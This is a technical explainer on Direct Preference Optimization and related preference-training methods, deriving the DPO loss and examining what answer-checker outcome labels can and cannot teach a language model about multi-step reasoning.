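# Direct Preference Optimization and the Limits of Outcome Labels for Reasoning

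## How language models learn from preferences and graded answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was then the most successful way of fitting language models to human preferences. They tested it on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

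In mathematics and programming, a computer program can take the place of a person in judging which of two responses is better, by checking which final answer is right. These labels are easy to produce and hard to dispute, but they don't show whether the steps leading to the answer were sound. How much a model can learn about reasoning from them depends on how preference training works, and preference training builds on a few older ideas.

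### Probabilities over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("learning" might be one token, or two: "learn" and "-ing"). Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write this as

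$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $m$ tokens, and $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before position $j$. The symbol $\pi$ denotes the policy, the usual name for the model under training when one thinks of it as a probability distribution over responses.

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. Real responses are much longer, and for 500 tokens at 0.9 each the product is about $10^{-23}$. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term per token. When the log-probability of a response rises during training, the increase may come from any of those terms, and the total does not show which.

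A reasoning trace is the written steps that a model produces before its final answer. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils, and 5 of the pencils are broken. Asked how many pencils the shop can sell, a model might write "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31" and then answer 31. The model generates the trace the same way it generates any other text. The probability of the full response is the probability of the trace given the problem, times the probability of the answer given the problem and the trace.

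Models get their initial probabilities from pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised because the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model family, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by experts or by a stronger model, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. They minimize $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ averaged over these demonstrations, which is the pre-training objective applied to a smaller and better collection of text. For a mathematics model, the demonstrations are worked solutions. This trains the model to imitate every token of every demonstration, and the data contain no examples of what to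 avoid.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

According to Rafailov and colleagues, researchers moved from demonstrations to comparisons because picking the better of two responses usually takes less effort than writing a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons in a three-stage pipeline: supervised fine-tuning, fitting a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model.

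After fine-tuning the model, developers freeze one copy as the reference model and continue training another copy as the policy.

To fit the reward model, they sample two responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and ask human labellers to choose. The reward model is often the fine-tuned language model itself with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a complete response. An older formula for choices between two options, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers with the labellers' choices:

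$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $y_1$ has a reward of 2 and $y_2$ a reward of 1, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ is $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5.

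Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. In the example with a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the response with the higher reward and 1.31 otherwise, so the reward model changes most in response to the choices it gets wrong.

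The formula assumes that preferences fit on a single scale, and groups of people can violate this. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three labellers who rank three answers differently: one puts them in the order 3, 1, 2, another in the order 2, 3, 1, and the last in the order 1, 2, 3. Two out of three then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two out of three prefer 2 to 3, and two out of three prefer 3 to 1. No assignment of rewards reproduces that circle. (Pairs that set a right answer against a wrong one cannot form such a circle, so this particular objection has little force for mathematics.)

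In the reinforcement learning stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training increases the score under a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training maximizes the average reward of the policy's own responses minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses sampled from the policy. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to produce a certain response, the log ratio is 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the penalty for that response is about 0.14 units of reward.

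Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model learned from responses typical of the reference model, so its scores are less reliable for text that looks different. Without the penalty, the policy can also end up producing only a few high-scoring responses.

The standard optimizer for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change a token's probability. PPO uses another network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect from each point in a response. The whole pipeline takes a lot of computation because it involves several large networks and the policy has to keep generating new text throughout training. DPO trains the policy directly with a loss of the same form as the reward model's, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor new text during training.

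### Answer checkers and verifiable rewards

When a problem has a known answer, a program that checks answers can replace the labeller and the reward model. This checker can be very short. In its tests on school arithmetic, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses a text pattern to extract the last number in the response, and accepts the response only if that number exactly matches the known answer. This crude rule would reject a response that reaches the right total and then adds a remark containing a different number. Benchmarks with harder mathematics usually require the answer in a fixed format, often inside a LaTeX box, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes. For code, the checker runs the program against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek took test cases from the programming site LeetCode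 for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Some checkers give graded scores. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 whose rules give 2 points for an answer that fully matches the known one, −1.5 for a partial mismatch and −2 for a missing or unreadable answer. The rules also add or subtract a point for format. All of these scores depend on the final answer or the layout of the response.

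An outcome label is a judgement on a whole response based only on whether the final answer is correct. A process label is a judgement on the reasoning itself, usually one step at a time. Suppose the model answers the pencil problem with "3 × 12 = 35, 35 − 5 = 31". The two errors cancel and the answer is 31, so the outcome label is "correct", but the process label for each step would be "wrong". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* points out that a model graded only on its final answer can get full credit whatever its reasoning. A person judging a whole response may also consider the reasoning, so not every label on a whole response is an outcome label.

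Developers can use outcome labels in several ways. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares some of them on mathematics. In the simplest, rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers sample solutions from the model, discard those with wrong answers, and fine-tune on the rest. For DPO, they pair a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem, usually before training begins. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the checker's result is the reward. The model attempts some problems, the checker scores the attempts, training updates the model, and the updated model makes the next attempts. Responses sampled from the current version of the model are called on-policy data.

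DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known model trained with RLVR. During its development, DeepSeek trained a version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero purely on rule-based rewards. As a side effect, this version mixed languages within its responses, which a check on the final answer does not detect. According to Zeng and colleagues, the developers corrected this by adding supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training in the later stages.

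For the rule-based stage, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced in their mathematics work. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem and scores each one. It then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, again under a KL penalty. For example, if one of four responses is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. With outcome labels, every token in a response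 receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a mistaken one. Shao and colleagues also describe a version with process labels, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps that end at or after it. The group average replaces PPO's value model, which saves a lot of memory. The original GRPO experiments still used a trained reward model, which RLVR replaces with an answer checker.

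### The problem sets behind the early experiments

Most early experiments on preference training for reasoning used two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K contains about 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, solved only around 15% of them. MATH consists of competition problems in seven subjects, which *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) lists as prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Many later papers report results on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. The problems in both collections have short final answers that a program can check.

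For much of this research, GSM8K and MATH were hard enough to show differences between methods. In 2024 Shao and colleagues used GRPO to raise the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, sampling 64 responses to each training problem.

GSM8K and MATH are now too easy to distinguish between frontier models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the best models score close to the ceiling and the differences between them are within statistical noise. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, which put it in the study's highest category of saturation. The study also lists contamination, the presence of test problems in training data, as a known issue with MATH-500, so part of those scores may reflect memorization. GSM8K is easier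 still, and *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports near-perfect scores by frontier models on the much harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A five-point improvement on GSM8K or MATH in a small model from 2024 is therefore weak evidence about what the same method would do for a frontier model today.

Models with near-identical scores can still differ in how they solve problems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave a language-model judge only correctly solved transcripts of easy items, and tested whether comparing them in pairs could predict how well the models would do on harder items. Averaged over science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with the saturated scores alone. The finding is less secure for mathematics, where the comparisons did no better than the saturated scores in three of the five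 half-year periods tested, including early 2026. In coding and cybersecurity the comparisons predicted well throughout, so correct responses in those fields differ in ways that relate to ability, even though they all receive the same outcome label.

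## How DPO does without a separate reward model

DPO starts from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty. For any reward function, a known formula gives the policy that maximizes this objective, and Rafailov and colleagues solved that formula for the reward. They then took the loss normally used to fit a reward model and replaced the reward model with the policy.

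### Deriving the loss

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so it fits inside the same average as the reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, goes through the algebra line by line. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the maximization into a minimization. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, everything then fits into one fraction:

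$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(x, y)} \right], \qquad \text{where } q(x, y) = e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability of a response times a factor that grows with the reward. If these products added up to 1 over all possible responses, the expression would be a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They don't add up to 1, but dividing each of them by their total fixes that. The total is the partition function:

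$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ shifts the objective by $\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every policy and so has no effect on which one is best. The best policy is therefore the rescaled denominator itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct response by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and after rescaling the best policy solves the problem 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$ and the success rate is 99.98%. All correct responses get the same factor, so the ratio between the probability of a response that reached the answer by luck and that of one with sound reasoning is the same as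 in the reference model.

Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ responses of just ten tokens. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

which still contains $Z(x)$. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. (It would not cancel if the pair compared solutions to two different problems.) What remains is a preference probability that depends only on the policy and the reference model. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, where θ stands for the network's parameters,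 and making the observed preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) \big) \Big]$$

Here $\hat{r}_\theta(x, y) = \beta \big( \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$ is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response. The loss takes about four lines of code and needs four numbers for each pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference model.

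### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[ \sigma(-m)\, (g_w - g_l) \big]$$

Here $m$ is the margin, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy. The difference between these two gradients pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's contribution to the update.

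At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and so is the margin. Every pair therefore has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.693, and a gradient weight of 0.5, even if the reference model already assigns a much higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response is about one-twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.378. If the log-ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.5, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.622, so a pair in the wrong order gets about 1.6 times the weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the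 language model could degenerate.

A smaller β lets the gap between the log-ratios grow larger before the weight becomes small. The weight falls to 0.05 when the margin reaches 2.9, which takes a gap of 29 with β at 0.1 but only 2.9 with β at 1. For a given β, the loss depends only on the gap. With β at 0.1, log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss of 0.474, even though the chosen response is less likely than it was at the start.

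### What the theory guarantees

Preferences cannot determine a reward completely, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so it doesn't matter which of them training finds.

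Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ for some policy π. The proof starts with any reward and subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is equivalent to the old one, and by the formula above it equals β times the log-ratio for the optimal policy. In the example with a 20% success rate and β at 0.5, the rewards 1 and 0 become 0.59 and −0.41, which still differ by 1.

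A reward written as a log-ratio can express any set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can describe. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable probability distribution exists. It does not guarantee that a particular neural network can represent this distribution, that a finite set of pairs is enough to identify it, that training will find it, or that the labels reward the right thing.

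Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine the first of these gaps. The derivation treats the policy as a table with a separately adjustable entry for every prompt and response. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities in the proportions $e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$, so all three are equally likely at θ = 0.

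Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the response worth 2 and the response worth 1. DPO correctly learns that the first is better, but it can only fit this by raising θ, which also makes the response worth 3 less likely. With β at 2, training settles near θ = 0.5, where the response worth 2 has probability 0.51, the response worth 1 has 0.31, and the best response has only 0.19. The average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.88, even though the example has no labelling errors or shortage of data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ, because it optimizes the average reward of the policy's own responses.

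The example is tiny and doesn't show how often this happens in a language model. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a corrected method, AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss. It matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did, which is some evidence that the problem occurs in real models too.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data when the policy or the reward model is too limited to represent what it should. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is, since DPO doesn't rely on the faulty reward model. In mathematics, an answer checker can replace the reward model, which removes the case that favours DPO.

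Shi and colleagues find that DPO has a further disadvantage when data is limited and the true reward is simple. They construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's estimation error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use few features can achieve roughly $(k \log d)/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features are relevant, the numerators are 10,000 for DPO and about 92 for the reward model, ignoring constants.

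The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, so the loss can be low even if the policy still favours the rejected response. In the worked example above, training raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 relative to that of the rejected one. If the reference model had made the rejected response 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one (a log-probability difference of 8), the rejected response would still be 20 times as likely after training, with the same loss of 0.474. Differences of this size are probably common between long reasoning traces, because their log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens.

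*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO can get stuck with policies that prefer the rejected response, and concludes that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. That conclusion seems too strong. The substitution in the derivation is valid for any reference model, and with perfect data and an unrestricted policy, both methods reach the same policy. As the paper acknowledges, the optimal RLHF policy also prefers the rejected response in these cases, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward.

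### What DPO removes and what it keeps

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that DPO still models reward, although it needs no separate reward model, value model or sampling during training. DPO uses the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model to represent reward, so developers still need the reference model to compute the loss.

DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry model, which fits outcome labels awkwardly. When human labellers disagree about two responses, some finite margin matches how often they choose each one. But an answer checker always picks the correct response, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 1 only if the margin is infinite. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the policy's final distance from the reference model depends on when training stops as well as on β.

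DPO depends above all on its preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses in each pair from the reference model and then labeling them. Many developers instead reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and according to Lambert, the field took until about that autumn to work out which data and settings made the method work well. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular.

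### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier produced the preference labels and also served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores.

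In the summarization task, versions of GPT-J (a model with 6 billion parameters) trained with DPO and PPO summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared their summaries with reference summaries from the dataset and preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people on this comparison 67% to 70% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). When the same models summarized news articles, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time.

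For single-turn dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on conversations that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the preferred responses in the test data. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform even the base Pythia-2.8B. They instead compared DPO with a stand-in for PPO that generates 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest, and DPO did about as well.

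None of these tasks involves multi-step reasoning. Writing a summary or a film review has no single correct answer that depends on every earlier step, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether DPO can teach a model to solve problems. Rafailov and colleagues also left open how well DPO generalizes to new kinds of input compared with an explicit reward model.

### How well the implicit reward judges new responses

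The implicit reward is a number for any prompt and response, so researchers can use a DPO-trained model as a scorer and compare it with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this with three language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, and the ordinary reward model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the ordinary reward model was more accurate more than 90% of the time. The implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst.

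Small differences in accuracy can affect later training. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. Before these rounds, the model's responses beat GPT-4's 10.1% of the time on an instruction-following test. Afterwards, they won 13.9% of the time with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

Lin and colleagues trained on chat, instruction following and summarization, and their few results on reasoning are mixed. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, a test collection for reward models, DPO's implicit reward scored 73.6% and the separate reward model scored 62.0% after training on Chatbot Arena, a chat dataset. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the separate model scored 83.0%.

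One explanation for the gap is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use this idea to explain why training a reward model and then a policy can beat training the policy directly. A simple reward model is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well under it. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper, applies a similar idea to the implicit reward, attributing its weaker generalization to DPO learning to generate responses instead of learning to tell them apart. It also finds that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well.

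Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that this cannot be the whole story, because a model can learn to judge responses through the implicit reward without learning to produce them. To put every correct response 0.5 above every wrong one with β at 0.1, the policy need not raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model succeeds once in a billion attempts, the new policy can judge perfectly and still fail nearly every time. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and hard to find. Their implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it couldn't generate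 a single valid route. (The difficulty of generating may still explain why some DPO-trained policies perform worse than policies trained with RLHF, as the paper notes.)

Their explanation is that the implicit reward relies more on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward comes from token probabilities. Raising the probability of one word at some position lowers the probability of the alternatives, including synonyms, so rewarding one response can reduce the reward of a paraphrase. In a small experiment, the researchers trained models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, then reworded the responses. The explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the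 time, far below chance. The fix proposed in *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* is consistent with this explanation, since it removes the step that lowers one word's probability when another's rises.

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds of reward model from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either chat or mathematics data. The table shows their average accuracy in choosing the better of two responses. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

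| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

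The most worrying result for outcome labels is that the implicit reward, after training on one mathematics dataset, scored 51.5% on a different one. That is close to guessing, yet it was nearly perfect on new pairs from the original dataset. If it had learned to recognize correct solutions, it should have done well on both. It more likely learned phrasing that accompanied correct solutions in the training data. The explicit reward's 98.8% doesn't prove that it checks the reasoning, since both datasets may share some other feature that separates right from wrong solutions.

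For the chat-trained models, however, the implicit reward scored 10 points higher than the explicit reward on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues, who also trained on UltraFeedback, found the opposite: the explicit reward was 11 points better on RewardBench's reasoning section. The two studies used different language models and somewhat different test sets, and it isn't clear which difference matters. The claim that implicit rewards generalize worse is therefore well supported for chat and for changes in wording, but not for every change of subject.

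A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), fits the general pattern. It tests whether reward models can match a response to the style a prompt calls for, such as a terse legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. Of two models built on the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the explicit reward model chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs and the DPO-trained model in 55.4%. On mathematics and coding prompts, the scores were 59.2% and 54.1%. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code solutions for correctness before including them, so these scores reflect sensitivity to style, not the ability to tell a right solution from a wrong one.

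## What an outcome preference records and what it leaves out

DPO learns whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so much depends on how someone chose between them. A label can cover a single step or a whole response. Separately, the judge who gives the label (a person, a language model or a program) can look at the final answer or at the reasoning. The four combinations label the flawed solution to the pencil problem, "3 × 12 = 35, 35 − 5 = 31", as follows:

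| | Judge looks at the final answer | Judge looks at the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label covers the whole response | "Correct", because 31 matches the known answer | "Wrong", because the steps contain errors |
| Label covers one step | "3 × 12 = 35" is "correct", because the solution ended in 31 | "3 × 12 = 35" is "wrong", because the product is 36 |

Researchers have used all four. Answer checkers grade whole responses by their final answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) trained a reward model with a label after every step, but each label depended only on whether the full solution reached the right answer. For PRM800K, the dataset released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people judged the steps themselves as positive, negative or neutral. In *Reasoning Arena* (2026),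 a language model compares the final answers and the quality of the reasoning in two whole responses, then picks the better one.

Papers often treat the two distinctions as one. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process and outcome supervision by how often rewards arrive, and counts preferences between whole responses as outcome supervision. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also treats the choice as one of granularity. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) uses "outcome supervision" to mean that the learner sees every step of a solution, but no step is labelled valid or invalid. By these definitions, a preference from a mathematician who read two proofs line by line could count as outcome supervision. The definitions are reasonable for studying credit assignment, since the learner gets one judgement per response however that judgement was made. But they don't distinguish the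 mathematician's preference from a label produced by a program that reads only the last line.

Lightman and colleagues separated the effect of judging the reasoning from the effect of labeling each step. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label. A large reward model, itself trained on human step labels, supplied either step labels or whole-solution labels, and an answer checker supplied the third kind. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 solutions to new problems. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, followed by whole-solution labels from the large reward model and then by answer checking. So judging the reasoning helped even when the label covered the whole solution, and labeling each step helped further. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage over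 answer checking to better labels for solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. The experiment trained reward models, not DPO policies, so it doesn't show how large either effect would be in DPO.

### What DPO requires of a label

The standard DPO loss compares whole responses, so it determines only how much text a label covers. It doesn't depend on how the labeller decided, and Rafailov and colleagues give no rule about what the labeller should look at.

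Developers have used this freedom in different ways. For the models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a language model scored responses from 1 to 10 on qualities such as correctness, relevance and depth. It was instructed to rate mainly the final answer and ignore differences in reasoning length. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. These labels depend on more than correctness, so they aren't outcome labels in the strict sense. *CoME* (2026), which trains an agent to operate mobile phones, takes more account of the reasoning. Even when every sampled response leads to the correct action, it builds a pair by rejecting a response that got there through invalid steps.

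The rule can also be a ranked list of criteria. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares responses to legal questions on four criteria, in this order: whether they attempt an answer, are supported by the supplied context, are correct, and are complete. The first criterion on which the responses differ determines the preference. If the context doesn't contain the answer, only the first criterion counts, and declining to answer is preferred. Even with four criteria, only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons produced a preference, and the rest were ties.

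### Building pairs with an answer checker

DPO becomes an outcome method when an answer checker supplies the labels. In a typical example, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang, Yuan and colleagues sampled 30 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. A program compared each final answer with the known one and sorted the solutions into a right list and a wrong list. The researchers paired solutions from the two lists in order, returning to the top of a list when it ran out, until they had 10 pairs per problem. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round of training. The paper states that the method assumes a way to check the final answer but not the reasoning steps.

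Because the shorter list repeats, a single solution can supply much of the training signal on a hard problem. Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the right list so that it was never empty. If the model reaches the right answer in only two of its 30 attempts, the right list has three entries, and each is preferred in three or four of the ten pairs. A solution that reached the right answer by luck would account for about a third of the training signal from that problem.

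An answer checker also produces no preference pairs for a problem when every sample has the same result. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, and one that solves it 90% of the time has the same chance of getting all ten right. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to 4%. *MDPO* (2025) keeps only problems with both right and wrong samples, and argues that these are harder and more useful for training.

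### Why developers use answer checkers

Checking answers automatically takes little human effort. Pang and colleagues could grade roughly 225,000 solutions per round by matching text. PRM800K, a large human-labelling project, has 800,000 step labels but covers only 75,000 solutions. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their data because annotators disagreed too often or had flagged the problem as ambiguous, which left usable annotations for 1,560 solutions containing 9,856 steps.

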